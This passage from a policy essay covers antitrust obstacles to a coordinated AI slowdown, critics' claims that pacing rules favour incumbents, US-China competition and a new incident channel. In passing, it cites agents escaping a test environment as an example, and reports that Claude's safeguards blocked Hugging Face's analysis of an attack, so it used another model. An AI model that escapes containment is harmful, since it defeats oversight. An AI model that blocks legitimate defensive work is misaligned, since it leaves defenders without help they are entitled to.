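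That precedent would probably cover a warning that agents had escaped from a test environment. It is much less helpful for talks about release dates, training budgets or the pace of development, which are central to competition. Clearance also binds only the agency that gives it. Consumers and state governments could still sue, although a court might find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

Congress could give more protection with an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. This goes further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Competition officials from both parties are sceptical. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Jonathan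 Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, argues that real safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

Kanter is probably right about sharing information on threats, but an agreement to delay training is harder to fit into existing law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection, as Holland & Knight notes, and it suits joint research better than agreements to do less research. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. It could cover a temporary slowdown if the president wanted one, but Trump has rejected the idea.

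An independent intermediary could collect notices and tell competitors only what they need to know. The Frontier Model Forum already runs a voluntary information-sharing arrangement, though *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found few public details about how it works. An intermediary reduces the risk of leaking commercial plans, but it can't make an unlawful agreement lawful. If all the developers promise the same auditor to stop at the same point, a court may treat those promises as an agreement between the developers.

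The best combination would be a law requiring notice, plus an inspector who reports only whether each developer is complying. Until Congress acts, companies can share safety incident reports and announce their own delays with much less risk than bargaining over a common timetable would carry.

### Would the rules protect today's leaders?

Critics of Amodei's plan suspect the companies want less competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that "onerous regulations will strangle new companies in the cradle" because only rich, established firms can afford to comply. It adds that pacing would let unprofitable companies spend less on training without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them.

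The magazine compares the plan with the American railway cartels, which lobbied for published rates so that members could not secretly offer discounts. It argues that Amodei's wish to verify that every company keeps its commitments serves the same purpose. It also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another evaluator, $1 billion over five years.

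Amodei answers that regulation should cover every American frontier company, including those that would not cooperate voluntarily. Anthropic would then face the same limits as its rivals. This addresses the charge of favouritism among the leading companies, but not the charge that they would gain as a group.

A registry by itself should be a small burden for newcomers. Heron would need about 347 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $700 million at $2 each, and filing a form would add little to that. Compulsory audits, licences and long waits would cost far more. Unlike a registry, a joint slowdown would also save incumbents money.

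Staged release is harder on developers who publish their models' parameters, because they can't restrict access to a model or withdraw it after publication. The American Conservative points out that Hugging Face had to analyse the July attack with GLM, an open Chinese model, because Claude's safeguards blocked the work. A staged release needs to reach defenders early, including those who aren't large customers.

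The companies' financial interest is a good reason to discount their support as evidence of danger, but the danger could still be real. Governments could limit the benefit to incumbents by paying evaluators from a common fund, admitting new companies on published terms and making any joint limit expire unless renewed. If developers objected to all of these conditions, they would strengthen the critics' case.

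### Does American restraint hand the lead to China?

US rules do not bind Chinese developers. According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Trump dismissed Amodei's call by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If Trump is right, a voluntary delay could be very damaging, because the estimates of the American lead given earlier are only four to twelve months. Two successive 90-day halts would last longer than a four-month lead.

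Some rules would cause less delay than that. Filing a notice should lose American developers no time against Chinese rivals, as long as Chinese intelligence doesn't obtain it. By the earlier calculation, a 90-day ban on using a new model for research would set a developer back 18 days if the model made research a quarter faster. The objection that rules would help China is strongest against a long pause or a low ceiling that only American companies observe.

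Even a full American halt would slow China too, because Chinese developers train some of their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation, and weaker American models would leave them less to copy or steal. The AI Futures Project therefore expects China to need about a year to catch up. If the gap is six months, China would take about twice as long as the Americans did to make the same progress.

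The group also argues that racing may not preserve a lead if China can steal the winning model soon after American developers finish it. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when the lead matters most. The group does not explain in detail how it reached the one-year estimate, which would be too long if Chinese companies relied more on their own research.

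Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. In a January 2025 essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, he argued that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips, so export controls could determine whether China got it at the same time as the United States. A longer lead would give American companies more time to work on safety before China caught up.

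Some theory supports a wide gap between the leader and the laggard. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A moderately hostile laggard holds back in the same way, but highly hostile competitors may behave differently. Export controls might therefore reduce the danger by keeping China less capable, or increase it by making the relationship more hostile.

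They also make it harder to persuade China to join an agreement. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, described Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Alberto also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping. If American companies slow down themselves, China has more reason to see American pacing as genuine, but it can still object that the United States wants to freeze the race while it is ahead.

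Xi has not rejected coordination in general. When he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for closer communication to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump said at the same summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### What the US–China dialogue covers

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" for AI. The statements were announcements, not a treaty, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

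In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let each side quickly warn the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks how the governments will define an "incident" and who the contacts on each side will be.

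After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Nothing the governments have announced requires either country to give notice of a training run. The channel would be for reporting incidents after they happen, and the exchange on testing would cover methods rather than particular models. The Straits Times reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

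A crisis line can lead to advance notice, but it may take years. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed to announce some missile tests in advance, and in 1988 they extended the duty to all launches of long-range land-based and submarine missiles. For AI, the two governments would first have to agree on which training runs count, who receives the notices and how each side may check them.
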